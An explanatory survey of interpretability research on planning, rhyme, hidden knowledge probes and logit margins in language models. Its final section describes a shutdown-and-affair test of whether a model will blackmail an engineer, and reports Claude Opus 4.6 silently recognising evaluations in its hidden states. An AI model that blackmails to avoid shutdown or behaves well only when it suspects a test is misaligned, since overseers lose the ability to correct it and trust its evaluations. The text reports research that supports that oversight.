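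Kim and Lee (2026), in *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, studied how models trained only on text represent whether a word takes "a" or "an". Spelling is only a rough guide, as "an hour" and "a university" show. They trained a linear classifier on the input embeddings of words whose spelling and sound agree, such as "banana" and "apple", and tested it on the exceptions. It classified 41 of 41 exceptions correctly in a Llama model, 39 of 41 in a Qwen model and 49 of 50 in a Gemma model, all with 1 to 3 billion parameters. When they removed the direction the classifier had found, a second classifier did no better than chance in cross-validation, so the models store this property along a single direction.

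The models also use the "vowel sound" direction for words they have never seen. Kim and Lee built 500 artificial tokens that differed only in how far they pointed in that direction. They put each token into a Chinese sentence meaning "I saw a ___" and had the model translate it into English. As the token moved in the vowel direction, the more likely article changed from "a" to "an". The model can't have memorised the article for these tokens, because they didn't exist during training.

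In ordinary writing, though, the noun isn't in the prompt, and the model has to anticipate it. Kim and Lee used Future Lens to test whether it does. Suppose the model is about to choose the article at position t. They fitted a linear map

F(h_t) = W·h_t + b

which takes a hidden state at that position and estimates the final hidden state at the next one, from which the model will predict the noun. Decoding this estimate gives a list of likely nouns. In late layers, the correct word was among the top five about 90% of the time, well above the rate for the words after randomly chosen tokens.

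The 90% figure comes from favourable cases. Kim and Lee kept only examples where the model's top predictions for both the article and the following word matched the real text, which excluded nouns the model predicted poorly. They applied the same filter to the random tokens, so the comparison is fair, but the figure would be lower across all articles in ordinary text.

To test whether the model uses its forecast, the researchers ran the map backwards. They had restricted W to be an orthogonal matrix, so its transpose is its inverse, and they used it to translate the "vowel sound" direction from the noun's position back to the article's. When they set a hidden state's component in that direction to the average for the other article, the model switched articles in 84% to 90% of cases at the best layers. In late layers, however, the hidden state also contains the choice of article, so some of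 these switches may come from changing that choice directly rather than the forecast behind it.

However, when Kim and Lee asked the models whether an artificial word began with a vowel sound, moving the word in the same direction had only a weak and inconsistent effect on the answer. As with addition and grammar, the models could use the property without being able to report it reliably.

The article test shows backward planning over the shortest possible distance. Anticipating "accountant" helps the model predict the next token, so training rewards it immediately. Longer plans lack this immediate reward, since knowing the rhyme at the end of a line usually does little to help predict the line's first word.

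### Rhymes in open-weight models

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) searched for stored rhymes in more than ten open-weight models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families. They trained linear probes to predict the last word of a couplet from earlier hidden states. In the largest model of each family, probes at the line break did much better than probes at the words that followed. In Gemma 3, the line break's advantage over the next position grew from 11 percentage points in the 1-billion-parameter model to 38 in the 27-billion-parameter model.

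This could be a sign of planning or simple copying. Attention can copy the last word of the first line to the line break. That word determines the rhyme, so a probe there could succeed even if the model never used the copy.

Ma and Rui took hidden states from a run with a different rhyme and inserted them into the original run. In Gemma 3 27B, replacing the state at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme when done in the early layers, but the effect fell sharply around layer 30. Replacing the state at the line break began to work at about the same depth, and at layer 33 the second line used the rhyme from the other run 63% of the time. They used only five pairs of prompts, so the 95% interval runs from 48% to 78%. The model thus moves the rhyme information to the line break partway through the network. Five attention heads account for about 90% of the effect.

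In Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B, probes found the rhyme in the state at the line break, but replacing that state had almost no effect in any layer. These models encode the rhyme at the line break, but when they use it, they take it from the last word of the first line.

Even the result for Gemma is weaker evidence of planning than Claude's couplet. Ma and Rui measured whether the second line switched to the other rhyme, which the model can do by storing only a sound, such as "-ight". It doesn't have to choose between "night" and "light" in advance, or write the earlier words to suit either one.

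Hanna and Ameisen also gave their Qwen3 models the first lines of 985 couplets. The larger models rhymed more than half the time. Their circuits represented what to rhyme with and when the line was about to end, but even the large models seldom planned far ahead. The researchers induced some planning in prose by steering the models towards a particular word. With this steering, both forward and backward planning increased with model size, and forward planning developed sooner.

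Claude 3.5 Haiku planned its rhymes, while most of the open-weight models that these researchers examined appear to rhyme with little planning. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, since Gemma with 27 billion parameters and Llama with 70 billion both stored the rhyme at the line break, but only Gemma used it. Training data or architecture may matter more. The groups also used different methods, and a search for readable features can miss a plan that the model stores in another form.

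### Criteria for planning, and a test on code

Studies of single couplets leave a good deal to the researcher's judgement. Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, turned the idea into criteria that a mostly automatic procedure can check. They use a sparse autoencoder to break hidden activity into features. While the model is predicting the next token, a feature counts as planning for a later one if it meets two conditions:

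- **Future-token encoding.** When the researchers apply the logit lens to the feature's direction, the later token is among the highest-scoring ones.
- **Precursor influence.** Subtracting the feature at an earlier position changes the next token, changes at least one token between the next and the later one, and removes the later token from the output.

Nainani and colleagues call it improvisation when a feature encodes the later token but only affects the output just before that token appears. They classify a case as "can't say" when the intervention produces nonsense or when the later token already appears in the prompt, because the model may only be attending to it there.

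When given the line about the carrot, Gemma 2 2B answered "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". No feature met both conditions. Features that promoted "habit" mattered only at the last step, where cues about sound combined with cues about compulsion from "had to grab". The small model improvised an acceptable rhyming line, so a good rhyme alone is not evidence of a plan.

The results for computer code were mixed. Nainani and colleagues took 60 short programming tasks that the model solved correctly and found that it switched between planning and improvising, sometimes from one token to the next. The table gives three cases that met their criteria.

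| Task | Next token | Later token it prepares for | What the model wrote after suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort pairs by their second element | a comma | "1", the index of the second element | a closing bracket, which ended the function |
| Compute a tetrahedral number | an opening bracket | "2", from the factor (n + 2) | a function that calls itself |
| Form the largest number from some digits | "digits" | "sort" | a line starting with "max_num =" |

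In the sorting task, the comma makes sense only if an instruction about how to sort follows it. Without the feature for "1", the model closed the bracket instead, and the program failed its test.

The tetrahedral case is less convincing. The formula is n(n + 1)(n + 2)/6, and the procedure traces the plan for the "2" back to the network's first layer, at the word "find" in the task description. The model is very unlikely to have worked out a formula by then. Suppressing "2" may have pushed the model towards another method by making the formula harder to write, even if no plan existed at that point.

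The criteria can also miss plans, because they require the next token to change. "Prepared to face the" fits "fight" and "light" equally well, so the model could have fully planned its ending while writing those four words and still fail the test. The test would detect the plan only at "coming".

Nainani and colleagues also compared the instruction-tuned model with the base model it came from. The base model did just as well on tasks that the tuned model solved by improvising, but worse on tasks that involved planning. It still showed signs of planning, and they conclude that instruction tuning refined an ability the base model already had.

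### How far ahead

Rhymes and brackets are special cases because a later token restricts the earlier ones. To see how far models look ahead in general, Ma and Rui ran their probes on 1,200 passages from the Pile, a large and varied collection of text. The probes' accuracy fell steadily with distance, and at eight tokens they did no better than a baseline that used only token frequency. This fits the earlier evidence that a model's general look-ahead comes mostly from features that also help predict the next token.

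The probes did far better at decoding the rhyming word in Ma and Rui's couplets, which was also about eight tokens past the line break. How far ahead a token can be decoded therefore depends heavily on whether earlier text already determines it. Eight tokens isn't necessarily a hard limit for prose either, because each probe had to learn a separate direction for every token in the vocabulary from only 1,000 passages, and more data might extend its range somewhat.

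We might expect models to plan further ahead when they write out their reasoning, because the whole text leads to one answer. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to predict the final answer from the hidden states at each point in a model's chain of thought. They used 12 kinds of task and two models, Qwen3 32B and a 7-billion-parameter model they had trained on those tasks.

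In one task, Parity, the models determine whether a certain digit occurs an even or odd number of times in a sequence by writing out a count. The probe's accuracy stayed near 50% through most of the count and rose above 90% only after the model had counted the last digit. One digit earlier, the probe still could not decode the answer, even though the count was almost complete and the remaining digit was in the prompt. In another task, where the models determine whether two points lie on the same loop, the probe could decode the answer only once the model had written out a complete path or loop.

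On easier tasks, Xu and colleagues could often predict the answer early in the reasoning, though not precisely. They think the model forms a rough impression based on familiar patterns, then confirms or corrects it. They put this to use by using internal signals to decide when Qwen3 32B could answer immediately. This let them skip the written reasoning in up to 16.2% of cases, while overall accuracy fell by only 0.03.

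Xu and colleagues conclude that models have a "myopic" planning horizon. Their Parity result supports this for answers but is weaker evidence about methods. Someone who decides to count the digits one by one has a plan for the whole task without knowing the answer. A model could also represent "count, then check whether the total is even" from the start, and a probe for the answer wouldn't detect that plan.

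*Internal Planning in Language Models* compresses groups of hidden states into a small set of codes, instead of training a probe for a particular target, and measures how much the codes for the prompt reveal about the codes for the text that follows. This look-ahead was short on a formal grammar and longer on a path-finding task. Training models to predict several tokens at once made them only modestly less short-sighted, so the task seems to matter more than the training objective. The measure averages over many texts and involves no interventions, so it can't identify a plan in any single text or show that the model follows one.

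### Alternatives that never reach the output

A good planner often compares several options before choosing. In chess, for example, the value of a move depends on the replies to it. Ma and Rui cite Jenner and colleagues, who in 2024 presented mechanistic evidence that a chess-playing network had learned to look ahead. This goes beyond the Othello experiments, which established that a network represented the current board but not that it represented boards that could follow. But a chess network has to find good moves, while a language model can often predict text well without comparing alternatives.

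*Internal Planning in Language Models* reports that language models retain information about correct continuations that they don't write. How much they retain depends on task difficulty and model quality. When a path-finding problem has several valid routes, for example, the hidden states can carry information about a route other than the one in the answer.

Sion (2026), in *Before the Choice*, tested this more strictly and got a negative result. He preregistered the hypothesis, method and standard for success before looking at the final data. In each puzzle, the model reads the rules of a small network of randomly named places and answers with one letter, A or B, for its first move. Each move leads along a separate path to a reward. Sion used Gemma 4 31B because the other models he tried were barely better than guessing. At the puzzle size used for the main test, it chose correctly in 48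 of 60 preliminary trials.

He recorded the hidden state just before the answer and trained a probe to pick, from six candidates, the second place on the path the model did not choose. He tested it on pairs of puzzles that differed in the unchosen path but had the same best move, and counted a success only if the probe was right on both. Independent guessing would succeed on 1 in 36 pairs, about 2.8%. The probe succeeded on 2.0% of 293 pairs. A simple program that used a few features of the text and the model's choice, without tracing any path, reached 19.5%.

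The probe's negative result isn't evidence that the model ignores the path it rejects, because follow-up tests showed that the probe was at fault. The probe represented each candidate by the fixed input embedding of its random name, and in this form it couldn't reliably identify even places that the prompt explicitly linked to the chosen move.

Sion then replaced the fixed embeddings with the hidden states the model computed while reading each name. On the development data, the new probe was right on both puzzles in about 69% of pairs. This result was as inconclusive as the earlier failure. Only two places in each puzzle were two steps from the start, one on each path, so anyone who knew the place on the chosen path could find the other by elimination. A program that did this reached 81.8%.

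He therefore changed the puzzles so that the unchosen path had two branches, one leading to a reward and the other to a dead end. The two puzzles in each pair differed in which branch led to the reward. The candidates, the chosen move and the hidden states for the relevant names were identical in both, so elimination no longer helped and guessing would be right half the time. The probe was right 52.1% of the time, which is not significantly different from guessing (p = 0.18).

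This failure is more informative because the same kind of probe worked on comparable questions. It picked the first place on the chosen path from 12 candidates with 88.6% accuracy, and it identified which branch continued the chosen path with 75.6% accuracy. If the state before the answer had represented the unchosen branch as clearly as the chosen one, the probe would probably have found it.

But the result applies only to one model, one kind of probe and a few positions in the text, and Sion treats it as exploratory. The model may keep the information at the positions of the rules, where attention could retrieve it. When Sion put the rules that differed before the names, so that the hidden states for the names could reflect them, accuracy on the unchosen path rose to 70.3%. Even that doesn't establish that the model followed the path before rejecting it, because the rules determine where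 the path leads, and a hidden state can reflect the rules without the model having compared the two options.

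## Correct answers a model can recognise but does not give

Sion looked for traces of an option that a model had rejected. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024) makes a stronger claim, that models with 7 or 8 billion parameters often give a wrong answer while their hidden states indicate the right one. If this is correct, some of what looks like ignorance is a failure to output something the model has already worked out or stored.

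Orgad and colleagues first trained a linear probe on a model's hidden states to predict whether its free-form answers were right. The probe worked best on the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city". For Mistral-7B-Instruct on a set of trivia questions, the probe had an AUC of 0.85 there, compared with 0.71 at the last token of the response. The best method based on the model's output probabilities had an AUC of 0.75.

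They then sampled 30 answers to each question and used the probe to choose one. This raised accuracy on all three datasets. The gain was minimal on trivia questions that the model usually got right, but in some cases it was 30 to 40 percentage points. These included questions where the model mostly gave the same wrong answer and only occasionally the right one.

Detecting an error doesn't require representing the correct answer, though. A model's hidden state could encode that it is guessing, and a probe could use this to correctly flag "Boston" as doubtful even if nothing in the hidden state indicated Hartford.

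### Knowledge as a ranking

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, a study that shares several authors with the earlier one, raised this objection and proposed a definition of knowledge that avoids it. They compare different answers to the same question. Take every pair of one correct and one plausible incorrect answer, score both, and count how often the correct one scores higher:

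K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs)

If K is 1, the model has full knowledge of the fact according to that score. The definition works for any way of scoring answers, so K computed from the model's outputs can be compared with K computed from its hidden states.

Gekhman and colleagues call a score external if it uses only the probabilities the model gives to tokens. They tried three:

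- the probability that the model writes the answer, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens
- the same probability adjusted for the answer's length
- P(True), for which the model sees the question with a proposed answer and has to say whether the answer is correct; the score is the probability of the reply that means "correct"

The internal score comes from a linear probe on the hidden state after the model has read the question and the proposed answer. A model has hidden knowledge if the internal score gives a clearly higher average K than every external score.

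In an example with invented numbers, a model is asked who wrote *Middlemarch*, and both the author's pen name and her real name count as correct.

| Proposed answer | Correct? | Probability of writing it | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jane Austen | no | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| George Eliot | yes | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Charlotte Brontë | no | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Mary Ann Evans | yes | 0.02 | 0.60 |
| Thomas Hardy | no | 0.01 | 0.10 |

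There are two correct and three incorrect answers, which makes six pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. The model is more likely to write "George Eliot" than two of the wrong answers, and more likely to write "Mary Ann Evans" than one of them, so K based on these probabilities is 3/6, or 0.5. The probe ranks both correct answers above all the wrong ones, so its K is 1. The model would most often answer the question with "Jane Austen".

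### One thousand attempts

Gekhman and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B on roughly 1,700 hard-to-guess questions about spouses, authors, record labels and manufacturers, each with only one right answer. For every question, they collected each model's most probable answer and 1,000 random samples, and added the reference answer if the model hadn't produced it. A larger language model labelled the answers correct or incorrect, and its labels agreed with human ones more than 99% of the time.

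The probe had a higher average K than all three external scores for every model and every kind of question. Its K was on average 40% higher than that of the best external score, for example 0.70 instead of 0.50. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. P(True) was always the best external score, so even through their ordinary output, the models were better at verifying answers than at producing them.

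For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 samples were wrong. In 9% of all questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every wrong one, although the model had never produced it. Under stricter conditions, including a probability of less than 1% for the reference answer, the share was still 7.2%. An answer with a probability of 1 in 1,000 would be missing from 1,000 samples about 37% of the time (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37), so the model might still produce these answers, but a few more samples would be unlikely to include them.

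One of these questions was which company produces the Volvo B58. This is a bus, but BMW makes an engine also called B58. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo" 0.01, and never wrote the reference answer, "Volvo Buses". P(True) gave "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" the same score, 0.98. The probe ranked "Volvo Buses" first and "Volvo" second, for a K of 1.

This case is striking but not very convincing. The question contains the word "Volvo", so a rule that ranks answers higher when they share a word with the question would also get a K of 1. The probe's highest-scoring answer, "Volvo Buses", scored only 0.465, so the probe rated it slightly more likely to be wrong than right.

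The probe also reads the hidden state only after someone has added the proposed answer to the text. A high rank for "Volvo Buses" is therefore evidence that the model can recognise the answer when it appears in the text, but not that any hidden state represented "Volvo Buses" while the model was writing "BMW".

Choosing among the samples with the probe raised average accuracy modestly, from 21.2% to 23.7%, while choosing the most probable answer gave 22.3%. A perfect chooser would have reached 44.3%, so the probe often failed to pick a correct answer when the samples contained one. When the researchers added the missing reference answers to the samples, the probe's accuracy rose to 32.0%.

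### Twelve hundred times YES

Qwen3-0.6B, a small model, answered YES to every logic problem, but a probe could separate the valid conclusions from the invalid ones. Villuri and colleagues argue that most of the knowledge the probe found isn't hidden, because it is also present in the model's logits.

They use the logit margin, which is the logit for YES minus the logit for NO:

m = z_YES − z_NO

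If the software has to choose the more probable of the two words, it answers YES whenever the margin m is above zero. The AUC depends only on the order of the margins, so a model can order the problems well and still give the same answer to all of them, as six invented problems illustrate.

| Conclusion | Margin | Answer with the threshold at 0 | Answer with the threshold at 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
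| valid | 3.9 | YES | YES |
| valid | 3.3 | YES | YES |
| invalid | 3.0 | YES | NO |
| valid | 2.9 | YES | NO |
| invalid | 2.4 | YES | NO |
| invalid | 1.9 | YES | NO |

Even in the last row, YES is nearly seven times as probable as NO (e^1.9 ≈ 6.7), so the model answers YES to all six problems and gets only the three valid ones right. But the valid conclusion has the higher margin in eight of the nine pairs of a valid and an invalid conclusion, which gives an AUC of 0.89. The average margin is 2.9, about 4.6 standard deviations above zero (the standard deviation is 0.635). Villuri and colleagues call this distance the offset and measured +4.6 for Qwen3-0.6B. Raising the threshold for answering YES from 0 to 3.1 makes five of the six answers correct.

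In the real data, the threshold that raised accuracy to 81% was about 2.93, and it hardly changed when the researchers left out one of the 30 kinds of argument. Setting the threshold at the median margin worked equally well. This method needs no training, but it requires knowing that half of the conclusions are valid.

Worked examples had nearly the same effect. When the prompt included four solved problems, the offset fell from +4.64 to +0.01 and accuracy rose to 81.9%. The AUC of the margin hardly changed (0.88 to 0.89), and the problems stayed in roughly the same order. The examples apparently corrected most of the model's preference for YES but did little to improve its logic. Accuracy reached 90.2% when the model wrote out its reasoning, which is higher than any threshold could achieve, presumably because the model then computes something new.

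Training that rewards agreeable answers cannot be the only source of the preference for YES, because the base model already had an offset of +2.6 before any such training. The base model with 4 billion parameters had almost no offset.

Villuri and colleagues also varied the wording, the answer words and the order of the options for five models from three families. Across the 90 combinations with meaningful answer words, accuracy fell as the offset grew (rank correlation −0.93), while the quality of the ordering changed much less. So when a small prompt change makes a model look much worse at such a task, a good first guess is that the threshold has shifted.

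### The gap in larger models

| | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when answering freely | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy when limited to YES or NO | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| AUC of the logit margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Probe's advantage | 0.076 | 0.010 | 0.008 |

The probe's advantage over the margin nearly disappears in the larger models. When the models could answer freely, the 8-billion-parameter model did worse than the 4-billion one because 113 of its 1,200 replies contained neither YES nor NO, not because of logic or the threshold.

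The probe captures a little that the margin doesn't. The 4-billion-parameter model answered 82 problems incorrectly, and the probe got 63% of those right. But both measures are close to their maximum on this task, which leaves almost no room for a difference between them. Harder problems might show a larger gap at the same model size.

### Miscalibrated, concealed or absent

When a model's answers are no better than chance, comparing the margin with the probe can distinguish three causes.

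| Diagnosis | Logit margin | Probe | What could repair the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated | orders the cases well | orders the cases well | a new threshold or a better prompt |
| Concealed | near chance | orders the cases well | only access to the hidden states |
| Absent | near chance | near chance | neither |

Qwen3-0.6B's results on the logic problems mainly reflect miscalibration, with a small part reflecting concealed knowledge. To test whether their method would also show when knowledge was absent, Villuri and colleagues needed a task that the model couldn't do and that a probe couldn't solve by other means.

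The logic problems were unsuitable because an invalid conclusion can sound odd on its own. With the premises removed, a probe still reached an AUC of 0.82, and negated conclusions were especially easy to spot. Where the false conclusion only swapped who did what to whom, the AUC was 0.59 without the premises and 0.92 with them. The model therefore does use the premises, but less than the overall AUC of 0.96 suggests.

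The second task describes an ant that starts at the origin of a grid and makes moves such as "3 units left" and "2 units up". The model has to say whether the ant ends up at a given position. Each false position is the true end point of another path with the same number of moves, so the position alone does not indicate whether it is correct. A probe given only the position had an AUC of exactly 0.50.

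Qwen3-0.6B again answered YES every time. With four to six moves, the margin had an AUC of 0.54 and the probe 0.58, so there was almost no signal to find. With two or three moves, the margin reached 0.59 and the probe 0.70. The method evidently doesn't always produce a large gap between the two.

The short-path results do not fit the paper's main thesis well, and they come from the cleaner of the two tasks. On short paths, the margin captures less than half of the probe's advantage over chance, so this case looks more like concealment than miscalibration. "Absent" means only that a linear probe detected nothing. Sion's first probe also detected nothing, because of how it represented the candidates.

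### When the wording gives the answer away

In most studies of hidden knowledge, including that of Orgad and colleagues, the model writes its own answer, and the probe predicts whether it is right. The text of the answer may then contain enough clues to explain the probe's success. Villuri and colleagues limit the model's output to YES or NO to avoid this problem.

To test this, they had models write the conclusions of logic problems themselves. They compared probes with a simple classifier that used ten visible features of the answer, such as length, format and completeness. On kinds of problem that neither had been trained on, the ten features did about as well as the probes when a keyword rule graded the answers (AUC 0.87 against 0.86). When two strong language models graded them instead, the features were clearly better for the 4-billion-parameter model, at 0.95 against 0.82. These models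 often failed by writing fragments or half a conclusion, which a reader can see without examining the network's internals.

The keyword rule counted 15.7% of the answers as correct, but the judges accepted only 5.5% under a strict standard. Because the rule labels answers by the words they contain, any probe that detects those words will seem to detect correctness. Testing the probe on new kinds of problem doesn't fix this, because the rule mislabels answers there in the same way.

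Orgad and colleagues labelled most of their datasets with automatic rules, so this criticism applies to them in principle. But matching a short trivia answer against a list produces far fewer errors than judging a logical conclusion by its keywords, and fragments are presumably rarer among answers like "Hartford". Someone would have to run the ten-feature test on their data to know how much of the result holds.

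### Does the criticism reach the 40% gap?

A shifted threshold cannot explain the result of Gekhman and colleagues, because K depends only on how the answers to one question are ranked, and adding the same number to every score does not change the ranking. The probe also outperformed P(True) in every test. Comparing a probe with P(True) is very close to comparing it with the model's own output margin, although Villuri and colleagues write that earlier work had not compared probes with that margin.

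The criticism of free answers is also weaker here. All the candidates answer the same question, so a probe gains nothing from distinguishing easy questions from hard ones. The candidates are mostly short names of the right type, and their labels are good.

But Gekhman and colleagues report no test with surface features, which would be useful because of how they chose the probe's training data. The correct examples were the model's first-choice answers that exactly matched the reference answer. The incorrect ones came from sampling with the logits divided by 2, which makes unusual text much more common. The probe could therefore have learned in part to recognise the tidy, standard form of a name. The added reference answers have that form by definition, including the ones that the model never wrote in 1,000 attempts. This probably can't explain the whole gap, since many wrong answers, such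 as "BMW", are equally tidy. A classifier trained on only the text of the answers would show how much of the gap it explains.

The external scores could also be stronger. Some names are probable whatever the question is, so "Jane Austen" may beat "Mary Ann Evans" just because it is more common. Subtracting the log probability that the answer has without the question would correct for this:

score(a) = log P(a | question) − log P(a)

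Unlike Villuri and colleagues' correction, this shifts each answer by its own amount, so it can change the order of the answers. Villuri and colleagues recommend correcting for popular answers as a standard comparison, whereas Gekhman and colleagues corrected only for length.

The probe also had the advantage of training on 2,000 labelled questions, while the external scores had no training. The definition requires the probe to beat *every* score based on output probabilities, including one from a classifier trained on the whole next-token distribution. Taken literally, this condition is very hard to meet, because the full distribution preserves almost everything in the last hidden state.

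*What do your logits know?* (Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues, 2026) indicates how much information such a classifier can extract. The researchers showed pictures to three models that process both images and text and asked questions such as whether there was a blue sphere. The logits for "yes" and "no" revealed little except things that affected the answer, such as noise in the picture. But linear probes on more of the top logits could also determine the sphere's size and material, which the question hadn't mentioned, and sometimes features of other objects. In some cases, the top logits were as informative as summaries of the hidden states from all layers.

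P(True) may have its own weakness, because models can mix up the arbitrary letters they answer with. Gekhman and colleagues had the models reply "A" for correct and "B" for incorrect. When Villuri and colleagues used "B" for a valid conclusion and "A" for an invalid one, the margin of Qwen3-4B had an AUC of 0.03 for one order of the options, which means the model separated the problems almost perfectly but attached the letters the wrong way round. The models Gekhman and colleagues tested can't have reversed the letters this consistently, because P(True) was the best external score in their study. But if the models sometimes mixed up the letters, the gap would look larger than it is.

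So the 40% is a real difference between one trained probe and three untrained output scores, but it doesn't yet measure what can't be recovered from the outputs. Villuri and colleagues also go beyond their evidence when they claim that most of what earlier researchers called hidden knowledge is already in the logits. They tested logic and mazes, where the model can work out the answer from the prompt, while Gekhman and colleagues tested rare facts that the model has to retrieve from its weights. A gap of 57% in a model with 9 billion parameters suggests that size alone doesn't remove the difference for such facts.

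### Stored facts that only some prompts bring out

Gekhman's group does not seem to have published a reply yet to Villuri and colleagues, whose paper dates from September 2026. But Gekhman had already co-written *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026), which suggests another interpretation, that the right prompt may bring out knowledge that seems accessible only through hidden states.

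One study tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, using only the models' answers. A fact counts as stored if the model can supply it after reading the passage that leads up to it. It counts as known if the model also answers four separate questions about it, two of which ask about the fact in reverse. For example, a model might say that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, but not which famous band played its first gig there.

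GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts but failed to recall 25% to 33% without written reasoning. This standard is strict, because one wrong answer across the four questions counts as a failure to recall the fact. Reasoning before answering let models recall 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly.

Gekhman and colleagues used one wording per question, so all 1,000 samples for a question came from the same prompt. Some of the answers that never appeared might have been easy to get with a different wording. Their absence may therefore reflect the particular prompt rather than a general failure of the model to output them.

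In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Ruscio and Thompson (2026) examined hidden states just before models with 1 to 8 billion parameters answered factual questions with the wrong first token. In a substantial share of these failures, they could decode the right first token from the middle layers, where it ranked above the first tokens of other answers of the same type. The final layer gave another token a higher logit.

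The researchers edited the final hidden state to raise its component in the direction of the right token to the level typical of correct answers. In most of the models, this made the right token rank first in the majority of failures. That alone proves little, because they had to know the right answer to make the edit, and a large enough increase would make any token rank first. It is more informative that most of the full answers were still wrong, because the first token should usually have been enough if a model had the whole name ready and only failed to start it.

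Other tests compared two versions of a prompt that asked the same question in different formats, where the model succeeded with one and failed with the other. Copying hidden states from the successful run into the failing one increased support for the right token. The format had therefore changed how strongly the model's own computation favoured the answer, which fits Calderon and colleagues' explanation.

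### What a claim of hidden knowledge has to rule out

Anyone who claims that a model knows more than it outputs should first check that a new threshold, a different prompt or a classifier trained on the output probabilities wouldn't recover the knowledge. This check is often missing. For instance, *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (Park, Pyun and Jo, 2025) reports that probes choose the right option more often than the models do. Models can favour certain option letters, so part of such a gain could come from removing that preference. Anyone making the claim should also check that the text of the answers can't explain the result.

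Researchers must also show that the probe responds to truth and not to familiarity. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, give the example of Barack Obama and Chicago, two names that often occur together. A model can use this association to complete a true sentence about where Obama studied or a false one about where he was born. The researchers blocked attention to the subject of the sentence and measured how much the output changed, to separate errors that depended heavily on the subject from those that didn't. In Llama 3, existing methods detected the errors that didn't depend heavily on the subject with an AUC of 0.86 to 0.93, but those that did with an AUC of only 0.48 to 0.69. Errors based on a strong association had largely the same hidden states as true answers.

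The experiment by Gekhman and colleagues partly guards against this, because its wrong answers came from the model and probably include many strong associations. A stricter test would use only questions like the one about Obama's birthplace, where the most familiar answer is wrong.

Finally, a probe may measure how hard a question is for any model. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, trained probes to predict from the question alone whether a model would answer correctly. Probes on another model's hidden states often did about as well as probes on the model's own. This may be partly because the models were right or wrong together on 75% to 80% of the questions. On the factual questions where they differed, probes on the model's own hidden states had an advantage of about 5%, but they had none on mathematical problems.

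## Suspecting a test without saying so

Before releasing a model, developers test how it behaves in invented situations. In one of Anthropic's safety tests, a model learns that an engineer named Kyle is about to shut it down and that he is having an affair. The testers want to see whether it will blackmail him. If it refrains because it recognised the test, the result is a poor guide to what it would do to a real engineer.

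Recent Claude models sometimes write in their reasoning that such a scenario looks like a test, and testers can count these remarks. But a model could represent "this is an evaluation" in its hidden states without mentioning it, just as it can represent a spider or a rhyme. The count would then be too low, and good behaviour in tests would look more reassuring than it should. Researchers could check their readouts for Othello and trivia questions against right answers, but nobody has a right answer for whether a model represents a scenario as a test.

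### From a hidden state to text and back

A probe works only for a property that someone has chosen in advance, and the Jacobian lens (J-lens) gives only single words. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., May 2026) introduced a method that describes a hidden state in several short passages of text. It uses two additional language models, a verbaliser and a reconstructor. Both start as copies of the model under study, which doesn't change.

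1. The researchers run the model under study on a text and record one hidden state, usually from a layer about two thirds of the way up.
2. They put this vector into the verbaliser's prompt in place of one token's embedding. The prompt asks for an explanation of the vector, and the verbaliser writes four or five snippets, under 500 tokens in all.
3. The reconstructor reads only this explanation, without the vector or the original text, and produces its own estimate of the vector.
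4. Training brings the estimate closer to the original. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for a smaller error.

The researchers report the quality of the reconstruction as

1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

where h is the hidden state, ĥ the reconstructed one and h̄ the average of all states. Always guessing the average gives 0, and a perfect reconstruction gives 1. The finished systems reached 0.6 to 0.8.

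Text can score well without being readable. When the researchers started from plain copies of the model, some runs began producing garbled text even as the score rose. So they had Claude Opus 4.5 read many passages and describe what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of each, then trained both copies on these descriptions. This raised the score to between 0.3 and 0.4 before the main training began. It also gave the explanations their style and, as the researchers admit, unknown biases.

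Two networks that train together could also develop a private code, in which word order or the choice of synonyms carries the information. To check for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their parts and translated them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

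Anthropic used the method in its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. In one transcript of the blackmail test, the model decided against blackmail and never mentioned a test in its reasoning. The explanations of its hidden states included the sentence "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

To measure how common this was, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript and generated an explanation for each token's hidden state. Another language model judged whether each explanation referred to an evaluation. They counted a transcript as "aware" if at least one of its 50 explanations did. Two of the researchers graded 186 explanations by hand and agreed with the automatic judge on 97% of them.

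By this measure, the model was aware it was being tested in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of these ten, it never mentioned a test in its output. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a shorter account for general readers, gives rates of 16% on a test of whether the model takes destructive actions while programming and 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems. In the destructive-actions evaluation, the model never wrote that it suspected a test. The rate was below 1% for ordinary conversations on claude.ai.

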